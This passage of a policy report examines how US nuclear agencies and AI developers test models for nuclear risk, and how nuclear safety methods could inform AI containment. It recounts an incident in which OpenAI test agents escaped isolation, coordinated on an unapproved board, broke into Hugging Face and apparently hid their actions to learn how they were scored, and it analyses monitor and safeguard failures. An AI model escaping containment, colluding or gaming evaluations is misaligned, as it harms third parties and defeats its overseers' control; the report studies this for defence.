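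Complete separation would be a mistake, though, because few people have the necessary knowledge and many of them work in the weapons programme. A better arrangement would let the testers borrow weapons designers for particular tests and require the laboratories to report any surprising AI abilities to the testers. OpenAI's researchers with security clearances need a similar check because, although they know the models well, they are reviewing their employer's product for a customer.

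### Giving companies access to sensitive information

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who doubts that current models have dangerous nuclear abilities, also questioned in Gault's Wired article whether lightly regulated private companies should have access to such sensitive national security data. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of her view, Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb is "security theater".

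Together with her point about training data, this is a serious argument. If the models contain no secrets now, the easiest way for secrets to get into them would be for the government to give the companies closer contact with secret information.

The published arrangements show part of what these agreements cover. The NNSA tested Claude on government computers and gave Anthropic only general guidance and a list of indicators that the agency could lawfully share. Los Alamos ran the model where its data was kept, so the company didn't need a copy of the laboratory's files. When the machine is isolated, questions about warheads don't reach the developer's servers.

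This answer is weaker for training than for testing or ordinary use. Williams wants Genesis to draw on the government's "unique classified datasets", and the NNSA's request for ideas covered data for training. A model trained on classified data can retain some of it in its weights, so a copy of the weights could become as sensitive as the documents. The laboratories would then have to keep that version on their own machines permanently, and the company couldn't use it to improve its commercial models.

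Company staff could also leak classified information. The engineers who spent most of a year at Los Alamos presumably needed clearances, and some may later work for other employers. The penalties for leaking Restricted Data would still apply to them, but penalties are only a deterrent. The government also has far more experience supervising weapons contractors than supervising AI companies.

### Theft and espionage

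Spies could also steal what the partners share. In the CSIS analysis, research intern Jacob Wentz writes that the classified weapons systems are on isolated networks, which can still be attacked. He worries more about the less protected systems around them, where laboratories and companies prepare data, share files and train models. A hacker who broke into those systems to steal commercial AI secrets could also learn something about nuclear work.

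Each new partner gives spies another way to reach the laboratories' data. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect valuable data. The government's planned American Science Cloud would share scientific data among agencies, companies and universities, so a spy might get laboratory data from the member with the weakest security without attacking the laboratory.

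CSIS also warns that if hackers entered a system that mixes commercial AI and nuclear research, US officials might mistake ordinary industrial espionage for preparation for an attack on nuclear systems, and retaliate harder than they otherwise would. CSIS suggests that the prospect of harsher retaliation could deter some hackers. That benefit is doubtful because it depends on the hackers knowing that they are near nuclear work and on US officials identifying them correctly, while officials could overreact even if neither condition were met.

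Wentz thinks AI could help the laboratories find faults in the stockpile and detect intrusions, and he doesn't conclude that the partnerships should end. He wants the government to give AI companies more threat intelligence and protection. He also recommends strict identity checks for the Science Cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. Keeping that data out of the cloud would help most, since it limits the damage even if every other defence fails.

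In December 2026, the Financial Times cited security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation. According to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, this means the companies can probably keep out criminals, but perhaps not a sophisticated state operation.

RAND (2024) created the scale to help developers protect model weights. It studied 38 kinds of attack and matched each security level to a type of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. For one of those attacks, exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software, it estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success and one of the most capable states more than 80%.

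The newspaper learned of the ratings from two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify its report, according to Daily Sabah. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said publicly that neither fully reaches level 3. Anthropic had also admitted in an August risk report that it couldn't stop sophisticated state hackers or insiders, but said no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Newmoney's *Ευάλωτες σε Κινέζους χάκερ η OpenAI και η Anthropic* notes that the ratings describe the defences and aren't evidence that anyone has stolen a model.

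The ratings cover the companies' own systems, so they don't show that secrets on Venado are exposed. They matter more for the safeguards on the commercial models. Someone who stole Claude's weights could run the model without Anthropic's nuclear classifier. China, the country that most worries the officials, has had nuclear weapons for decades and doesn't need an AI model to learn the basics. It would be more dangerous if someone stole a model trained on American weapons data, or stole an ordinary model and passed it on to others.

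Rosen said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can reach, all of which could slow the companies down. She also wants the government to give the companies classified assessments of the threats they face. This would give them more secrets, which Khlaaf might object to, but the government can share information about how foreign hackers work without revealing how warheads work.

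## Who in government runs the tests, and who can check the results?

The NNSA leads the US government's testing of AI models for nuclear risk, while other agencies test for other risks. The NNSA publishes almost none of its findings, so outsiders mostly have to trust them.

### Where the NNSA's task comes from

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Energy to develop tools for checking whether AI models could produce outputs that pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The same executive order required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Voxlogue noted.

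By then the NNSA had more detailed instructions from Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. The memorandum put the Department of Energy in charge of assessing nuclear risk and gave the NNSA 120 days to work towards "rapid systematic testing" of models (White House, 2024). The agency would need computers for both classified and unclassified tests, automated tests that it updated regularly, and a way for specialists to question a model themselves. It would also need the legal and technical means to move a company's model onto government machines. The department would have to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of the NNSA getting access at the right classification level.

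The White House also told the department to test models both without major changes and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower subject) or other changes that could improve their performance. Testing modified models gives a better idea of what a skilled and determined user might get out of them. Anthropic doesn't say which of these versions were tested in its accounts of the work on Claude.

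Once a year the department had to send the President a summary of every nuclear evaluation, a recommendation on whether anything needed fixing, and a statement on whether its methods were good enough. The department would be judging its own work, but someone outside it would at least see its conclusions.

All these deadlines fell after Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025. The NNSA's 120 days ended that February, and the first yearly report was due in July. It isn't clear whether Trump kept the memorandum or whether any President has received such a report.

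The department still claims the leading role, though. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, published under Biden, lists a duty to lead the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk through the NNSA. A department web page still online in March 2026 describes the same role in almost the same words. This is good evidence that the general task survived the change of president, but little evidence about whether the 30-day deadline or the yearly report did.

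Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't settle the matter because it covers only models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't name the Department of Energy or the NNSA, so they could take part only as "other agencies" that officials may bring in.

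In late 2026, the NNSA's firmest duty was still to control the spread of Restricted Data, as the Atomic Energy Act requires. Its leading role in testing rested on a memorandum that may no longer apply and on the department's description of its own work. The June order was in force but gave the agency no nuclear task. None of these documents requires a developer to provide a model for testing for nuclear risks.

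### Who tests for what

The 2024 memorandum divided the testing by subject and by whether it was classified. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. Biden's officials specifically excluded nuclear risk from the institute's list. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of hacking ability. According to Lawfare's summary, the Department of Homeland Security would coordinate with other agencies on chemical and biological threats.

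This division makes sense because a biologist at CAISI can examine many dangerous answers without using classified information, while a nuclear specialist often can't. But a company might have to deal with several agencies about one model, and each agency might see only part of the danger. For example, someone planning to sabotage a nuclear site might need help with hacking, deceiving staff and nuclear engineering, and different testers would examine each of these.

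| Body | What it looks for | How it gets to a model | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Nuclear and radiological risk | With the developer's permission | Almost nothing about its findings |
| CAISI | Hacking, biological and chemical risk, and other dangers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Some flaws and repairs, through the companies |
| National Security Agency | Advanced hacking ability | Voluntary access under the June 2026 order | Neither the threshold nor the results |

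CAISI is the main point of contact for developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, according to Axios. In May 2026 the government extended the programme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters. Anthropic has given CAISI released and unreleased models, along with documents on their known weaknesses. Google DeepMind promised access to its models and data. Microsoft spoke of building shared datasets and ways of testing, but didn't name any models.

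Rozen and Godoy list hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and tampering with training data among CAISI's concerns, but not nuclear weapons. A company can therefore have an agreement with CAISI without the NNSA questioning its model. The NNSA could test Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok for nuclear risks only if it had its own arrangement with the company or CAISI brought it in.

In November 2024, the government set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute chairs. At its founding, the taskforce included the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The members planned to develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises. The taskforce lets specialists from different agencies work on the same model,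 but the NNSA remains responsible for nuclear questions.

Under the memorandum, agencies also had to send CAISI their test results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and CAISI would tell a developer about any serious danger. Anthropic seems to have worked more directly with the NNSA, which gave it guidance and helped it build the nuclear classifier. That probably worked better than passing secret findings through a third party, but it gave CAISI less reason to look at the findings.

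### What the Pentagon dispute did to the work with Anthropic

In February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency, including the Pentagon and the NNSA, to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use" of Anthropic's technology, though Fortune (2026) reported a six-month phase-out for some. Read literally, the order would also stop the government from testing Claude. That would be odd, because the public could still use a model that the government's nuclear experts were no longer allowed to examine.

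The Pentagon's measures were narrower. On 3 March it used two laws to bar Anthropic's products from the supply chain for its contracts, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the notice covered Claude only where customers used it as a "direct part of" their military contracts (Fortune, 2026). The NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy, so the Pentagon's ban probably didn't apply to the agency's tests, although Trump's order might have.

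Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts, with different results. In August a California court rejected the Pentagon's use of one law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law by a 2–1 vote. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

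The California court's injunction also covers related enforcement by other agencies, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That might have removed any legal obstacle to testing Claude. But an injunction against punishing a company doesn't oblige the NNSA to keep working with it.

The outcome of the Department of Energy's review of its Anthropic contracts isn't clear, so the partnership with the NNSA may have paused, ended or continued without publicity.

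The dispute didn't end all contact over safety. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that a senior Pentagon official and the Commerce Secretary spoke with an Anthropic executive about AI risks in September, though the Pentagon said its position hadn't changed. If the Pentagon can discuss safety with a company it has banned, the NNSA could presumably test that company's models without buying them.

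The appeals court case also exposed a conflict in what the government wants from a model. Steptoe notes that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a military operation could cost lives, but the NNSA's testers should be pleased when the public version of Claude refuses a question about weapon design. A developer can try to satisfy both by offering different versions to different customers, but each version may need its own tests.

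### The White House's secret framework

The White House had finished the testing framework required by Trump's June order by the beginning of August 2026, but still hadn't published it in mid-September, so outsiders couldn't tell what standard the companies had to meet. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. The public learned little about the review of OpenAI's Astra model beyond Sam Altman's statement that the company had submitted it and that the process was "productive".

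The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, asked the White House to release the framework. This seems reasonable even if the benchmark has to stay secret. The White House could explain, without revealing the questions, which subjects the tests cover, who grades them and what happens when a model fails.

Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.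 Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money.

The same criticism applies to the NNSA. Its specialists decide what counts as dangerous nuclear knowledge, question the model and judge the answers. Liu's solution is harder to apply here, because most research centres don't have weapons designers. The weapons laboratories are federally funded research centres that do, but they work for the NNSA and want to use the models themselves.

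A second weapons laboratory could still repeat some of the tests without knowing the first team's conclusions. The check wouldn't be fully independent, but it would catch some ordinary mistakes, such as a specialist overlooking a dangerous answer. The Secretary of Energy could also use existing authority to send in department officials from outside the NNSA. Members of Congress with the right access could ask for the findings, but they would need technical advisers to judge them.

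### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress, showed in 2026 that an outside body can test AI models without anyone's permission. Its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Covert testing keeps a company from preparing its model for the test.

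The investigators picked the four services using survey and web traffic data. They randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Each service produced usable information in less than 12 hours. All four also resisted in some way, such as by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past this with common techniques, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

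The GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable. It said the information wasn't new, but that the models had compiled within hours what might have taken a person weeks or months. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum's nuclear experts expected AI to mostly speed up existing threats.

According to MeriTalk, the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured only one moment, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't show which service was safest. Another limit is that the investigators put the plans together themselves, also using outside sources and their own experience, so OpenAI reasonably asked which details had come from ChatGPT.

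There were only four tests, one for each service, and unlike the novice trial in biology, they had no comparison group without AI. The claim about hours instead of weeks therefore seems to be a judgement rather than a measurement. The GAO's work is better evidence about safeguards, because it shows that people with ordinary accounts could get past the protections on four leading services in the spring of 2026.

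It doesn't show that the same people could have got nuclear secrets. The scenarios involved conventional attacks, and a model can't reveal information it doesn't contain. The nuclear filters may also be stronger than the ones the investigators encountered.

The GAO would have trouble running the same kind of test for nuclear weapons, because its investigators would face the same secrecy rules as an AI company's testers. It could more usefully audit the NNSA's testing programme. Auditors with clearances could check how many models the agency has tested, whether it met its deadlines and whether developers fixed the problems it found. They wouldn't have to decide whether a particular answer about weapon design was correct.

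### The case for secrecy

The NNSA has good reasons to keep much of its work secret. The questions and answers may contain Restricted Data, and even the scores can be revealing. If the agency announced that a model did badly on one part of weapon design and well on another, a reader would learn which of the model's answers to believe.

Announcing that a model failed a test can also be dangerous, because someone looking for help with a weapon would learn which model to try, perhaps before the company had fixed it. The problem is worse for models with published weights, which the developer can't take back.

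Secrecy may also make companies more cooperative. The tests are voluntary, and a developer that expects embarrassing publicity might stop offering early access. This is a weaker reason for secrecy than the others, because here secrecy protects the company as much as the public, but a government without legal power to demand access to a model has to take it seriously.

A few harmless-looking facts from each of 50 nuclear tests might also reveal more together than officials intended. In the 2024 memorandum, the White House warned that AI systems had extracted hidden information from redacted and anonymised data, and told agencies to consider this when deciding what to declassify.

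But officials can also use secrecy to hide things that are merely inconvenient. In October 2024 about 40 researchers took part in a two-day red-teaming exercise for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, and found 139 new ways to get past AI safeguards. The institute never published the study, and The Decoder reported that the reasons were political. The exercise did not involve nuclear secrets. If officials can decide case by case whether to publish, they will be tempted to hold back results that embarrass them or a company they rely on.

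### What the NNSA could publish

Outsiders need to know whether a test of an AI model's nuclear risks took place, whether it was serious, and whether anyone acted on the result. Most of this isn't secret information about weapons.

| Subject | What the agency could publish | What it should keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name, the test date and whether its safeguards were on | Where the agency keeps its copy and how it protects it |
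| Method | The number of testers, the hours they spent and the kinds of comparison they made | The questions, answers and marking guide |
| Verdict | Whether the model crossed a threshold described in general terms | Scores on particular topics |
| Remedy | Whether the developer made a change and the agency tested again | How someone could exploit the flaw |

There are precedents for publishing this much. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described weaknesses they found through their work with CAISI, and Anthropic said it had patched the ones in its safeguards. The GAO published its design, general findings and limits, but withheld its prompts, its methods for getting past safeguards and, in the detailed results, the names of the services. Anthropic also released test figures for its nuclear classifier, so some numbers can be published even when the NNSA is involved.

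Suppose the NNSA tests a model in March and finds that it crosses the agency's threshold when its safeguards are off. The developer adds a filter in April, and the agency retests the model in May. A notice in June could report all of this without revealing the test questions or answers. Readers would learn that the model was dangerous without its safeguards, which is important if the developer later plans to publish its weights.

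The agency would have to publish on a fixed schedule. If it announced only the models that passed, people would soon infer that any model it didn't mention had failed. A summary every six months, covering all the models tested in that period, would avoid this and give developers time to fix flaws. The agency could leave out a model whose flaw nobody could fix, as long as it reported how many models it had left out.

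The agency may already have to write much of what a public summary would need. The yearly report that Biden ordered would contain the findings, recommended fixes and an opinion on the methods, and the department could release a short version without the secrets. Outsiders still couldn't verify the findings, because they couldn't see the evidence, but they could notice if the NNSA hadn't tested a major new model or if a company kept selling a model that had failed.

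Publishing too little can also stop companies from fixing problems. Scripps News reports in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic told the GAO more detail would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Developers need more detail than the public does, so the agency should privately send them a fuller account, as far as the clearances of the developer's staff allow.

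### Other countries

The NNSA's partnership with Anthropic is the best-known case of a nuclear weapons agency testing a commercial AI model. In other countries, too, the agencies with nuclear weapons expertise are usually separate from those that test AI.

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models for hacking, chemical and biological risks and loss of control. It works directly with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A separate body, AWE, designs and builds the country's warheads for the Ministry of Defence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation supervises civil nuclear sites. An institute researcher judging a model's answer about warheads would face much the same problem as an Anthropic employee. AWE's scientists could help, but neither side would have much reason to publicize it.

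France created a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, in January 2025. The Prime Minister's security staff and the economy ministry direct the institute, which connects existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. Its link to the security staff might make it easier for INESIA than for an ordinary research institute to bring in weapons experts, such as those in the military division of the French atomic energy commission, which designs the country's warheads.

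Version 2.0 of the Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes, represents the country in much of its contact with foreign AI safety institutes. The China Academy of Engineering Physics designs China's nuclear warheads and is far more secretive than the American laboratories. Outsiders can't tell from the framework's warning whether the academy's experts have tested any Chinese model.

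The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material and facilities to check that countries aren't secretly making weapons. Its publicised work on AI is mostly about using the technology, for example to help inspectors review surveillance footage or to run power plants. Despite its apparent neutrality, it would be a poor place to keep the weapons information needed to grade AI models' answers, because most of its member states don't have nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help them get any. The agency could more safely advise on theft and sabotage, since its inspectors and security advisers already know a lot about protecting civil sites, which doesn't require warhead designs.

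## What could joint study examine beyond nuclear secrets?

Besides leaked nuclear knowledge, AI developers warn about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. They also warn about recursive self-improvement, which Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, describe as AI systems learning to improve themselves automatically.

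There seems to be no public report of a developer asking the NNSA or a weapons laboratory to study either danger. Publicly reported testing has been mainly nuclear, radiological and biological. The closest example is OpenAI's promise, quoted by Engadget, of "consultations on AI safety" for the weapons laboratories, but that is advice on how the laboratories use OpenAI's models. More may have happened in private, since Tucker reported that by August 2026 the White House was working with AI firms on secret safety measures.

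Developers have raised these dangers with the federal government as a whole. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists self-improvement and loss of control among the severe risks that federal rules should reduce. A nuclear agency has long experience keeping dangerous things under control, though neither subject is obviously part of its job. That experience could help in studying loss of control, the protection of model weights, emergency response, and the advice AI models give in nuclear crises.

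### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also appeared to work together to hide what they had done, according to Sanger and Volz.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was probably to find out how the test was scored.

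The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible.

None of this involved nuclear material or knowledge, so even a perfect nuclear classifier would not have flagged it. That makes it a good test of whether nuclear specialists can contribute anything outside their own subject.

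### Loss of control

Testers could give agents a task that is easier to finish by breaking a rule, then count how often the agents break it. They could also record whether an agent hides what it did, how long a monitor takes to detect the violation, and whether an order to stop reaches every copy of the agent. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until about nine days after it began.

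None of these is a standard measure yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposal for federal rules, points out that metrics for loss of control and self-improvement don't exist. It adds that building the whole system of tests and qualified assessors would take several years.

To study self-improvement, testers could measure how much of the work of building the next model is done by the current one, and how much of that work a person checks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in November 2026 that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a delay would leave time for these measurements, but the NNSA could add little to them because it doesn't train frontier models.

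Joint study could add more to research on containment. The weapons laboratories have long run isolated computers, and OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents clearly weren't isolated enough. But it would be risky to put an agent that looks for ways out on a network full of weapons data, especially after Anthropic's Mythos found weaknesses in secret government systems within hours. The laboratories would need a separate machine with no secrets on it.

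Nuclear security agencies also have staff who specialize in insider threats. A weapons site has to plan for a trusted employee turning against it, so it limits what any one person can do alone. An AI agent with passwords and permission to run code is in much the same position as that employee. Security staff could review each of its permissions and work out what damage it could do before anyone noticed.

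### Protecting model weights

RAND's five security levels already give companies a rough scale for how well they protect their model weights. A joint study could add practical tests, in which one team plays foreign hackers and another plays a bribed employee. The study could measure how far each team got, how long the company took to notice, and how many employees could copy the weights without a second person's approval.

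Weapons sites have well-established ways to protect against insider threats. They require two people to be present for the most sensitive work, and they give staff who handle weapons or dangerous material repeated medical and psychological checks. An AI company could adopt the two-person rule for access to its model weights without much difficulty, but engineers who can easily find another job would find the repeated checks much harder to accept.

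Nuclear accounting would be less useful for protecting model weights. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A company can still monitor how much data leaves its network, because a frontier model's weights are a very large file. The same check would help if an agent tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

Some lawmakers want to give this work to a different agency. In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, Senator Mark Kelly says he and Senator Todd Young have proposed that the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign adversaries. That agency knows more about hackers than the NNSA does, but the NNSA's experience would be more useful for personnel and building security.

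### Emergency response

When something goes wrong with an AI system, somebody has to notice, decide whether it's serious, stop the system and warn whoever is in danger. A drill could measure how long each step takes, preferably without the staff on duty knowing about it in advance.

The NNSA's response teams practise and deploy often enough to have routines for responding, including to false alarms. They could help a developer decide in advance who may shut down a model at night and whom to call at the company under attack. The dates of the Hugging Face case suggest that these ordinary arrangements weren't good enough in July 2026.

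The comparison is limited because the evidence of an AI incident lies mostly in computer logs, which the agent may have tried to alter, whereas a radiation detector gives a reading regardless of anyone's intent. The NNSA's teams also have no particular skill in reading such logs, so they could design the drill, but cybersecurity specialists would have to run its technical side.

Most proposed rules do not allow enough for how quickly an attack can unfold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress, under which outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a report sent at the deadline could describe an attack that was already over.

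### AI advice in nuclear crises

Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use them. An AI model can still influence such a decision if an officer asks it to summarise a crisis or compare the options.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested what eight models would recommend in 151 short scenarios. The researchers work at CSIS and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios from academic research and records of past crises, with identifying details removed. Seventy-six scenarios are about how far to escalate a conflict. The rest are about joining arms control agreements, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons, with 25 on each subject.

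In an escalation scenario, the model advises a country with nuclear weapons and picks one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The researchers put different real countries in the same situation. In some versions, they also added warnings that the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. These changes turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, which produced 380,560 answers.

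The benchmark has no correct answers. It measures what each model tends to choose and how easily the choice changes.

Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers, and Claude never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini had the highest rate of choosing not to escalate (58%) but also the highest rate of choosing nuclear use (1.9%).

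The models also often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24%, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | Escalation prompts where all five answers matched | Prompts where answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
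| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

An adviser who recommends a nuclear threat one day and restraint the next, when nothing has changed, isn't much use in a crisis. But some of the variation comes from the test, because Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that deliberately adds randomness to their answers. An operator could reduce that randomness to make the advice more consistent, but this wouldn't improve its quality.

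The country a model advised mattered more than the wording. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The extra sentences clearly raised the rate for only three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM. The differences between countries may not be bias, because some countries have a policy of threatening early nuclear use, and the models often mentioned such policies in their reasoning.

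A model's caution on one subject did not reliably predict its caution on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

The multiple-choice format probably explains some of these results. When the researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on conditions, as a real adviser would have done at once. The prompts were all in English, and each ended after a single answer, whereas a crisis goes on for days. Developers have since released newer models. Anthropic, whose entry was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the newer Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

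The most important gap is that nobody knows how human experts would answer the same scenarios. If experienced officers also disagreed on most of them, a model that matched its own answers 43% of the time would look less alarming. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers, and nuclear agencies could contribute most here. They could put the scenarios to people who have planned for real crises, then test the version of a model that an officer would use, with its own instructions and secret documents. Much of this work would fall more to the military's Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, than to the NNSA.

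Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed that the Pentagon treat AI in nuclear missions as a "high consequence" use, according to Defense One (2026). A senior official would have to approve the use in writing, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. That official would have good reason to want results like these for the specific system before signing.

### Three nuclear safety methods

The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how far the harm from an accident could reach. An accident could have serious effects outside the site at a facility in the top category, across the site in the next, and only close to the accident in the lowest. Officials assign the category as if the safeguards had failed, then decide which safeguards the facility needs.

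An AI version would rate a model by what it could do with its safeguards off, and would also have to account for what the model can access. An agent on an isolated computer and the same agent with internet access are different hazards, much as the same nuclear material is more dangerous in a form that can blow away.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely an accident is by breaking it into steps. Engineers start with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and list the safeguards that should deal with it. They estimate how often each safeguard fails, multiply the figures along each path to disaster, and add the results. For the Hugging Face case, the first event would be an agent trying to reach something outside its test. The next steps would be the isolation failing, the monitoring failing, and people responding too late.

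The third method is the rule designers call "always/never", which requires a nuclear weapon to work whenever the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. The two requirements conflict, because anything that makes a weapon readier to fire can also make an accident more likely. The US standard for "never" dates from the late 1960s and requires the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash.

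Some members of Congress want AI companies to keep a "kill switch" for stopping their systems, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The always/never rule is useful here because people forget the "never" half. A switch that always works is valuable, but a false alarm or a hacker might also set it off, and by then hospitals or power companies may depend on the model. A company should therefore test how the switch behaves both with and without a proper order.

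### Two safeguards that fail together

Suppose a company puts two safeguards between an agent and the internet, and each one fails once in every 100 times it has to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in every 10,000 times (100 × 100).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a mistake by the engineer who set them both up. Write *q* for the failure rate of each safeguard and *b* for the share of failures with a common cause. The chance that both fail is

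*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

The first part covers failures from the common cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide by chance. With *q* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about one in 900. Joint failures are now about 11 times as frequent, and more than nine in ten of them come from the common cause.

A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. Three independent safeguards would all fail together once in a million demands, but if the common cause disables all three, they would still fail about once in 1,000. The company would do better to remove the common cause, for example by having a different team set up the second safeguard.

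AI companies have particular reason to worry about common causes of failure because they often use one AI model to monitor another, and two models with similar training may miss the same things. The share of failures common to both could then be much larger than a tenth, though nobody seems to have measured it well.

### When the system looks for weaknesses

All these calculations assume that failures happen by chance, as when a pipe bursts. But an agent with hacking skills may try one thing after another until something works.

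A failure rate means something different when an agent searches for weaknesses. A safeguard that "fails once in 100 demands" may always stop 99 kinds of request and always let a hundredth kind through. It fails 1% of the time if requests arrive at random, but every time once an agent finds the hundredth kind and keeps using it. An agent can also defeat two safeguards with unrelated weaknesses if it finds both weaknesses, which makes its search a common cause of failure.

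Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one will succeed, even if the agents learn nothing from earlier failures. The table shows the effect of 1,200 attempts, roughly one for each agent in the Hugging Face case, if each has the same chance of getting past both safeguards.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,200 attempts |
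|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 11% |
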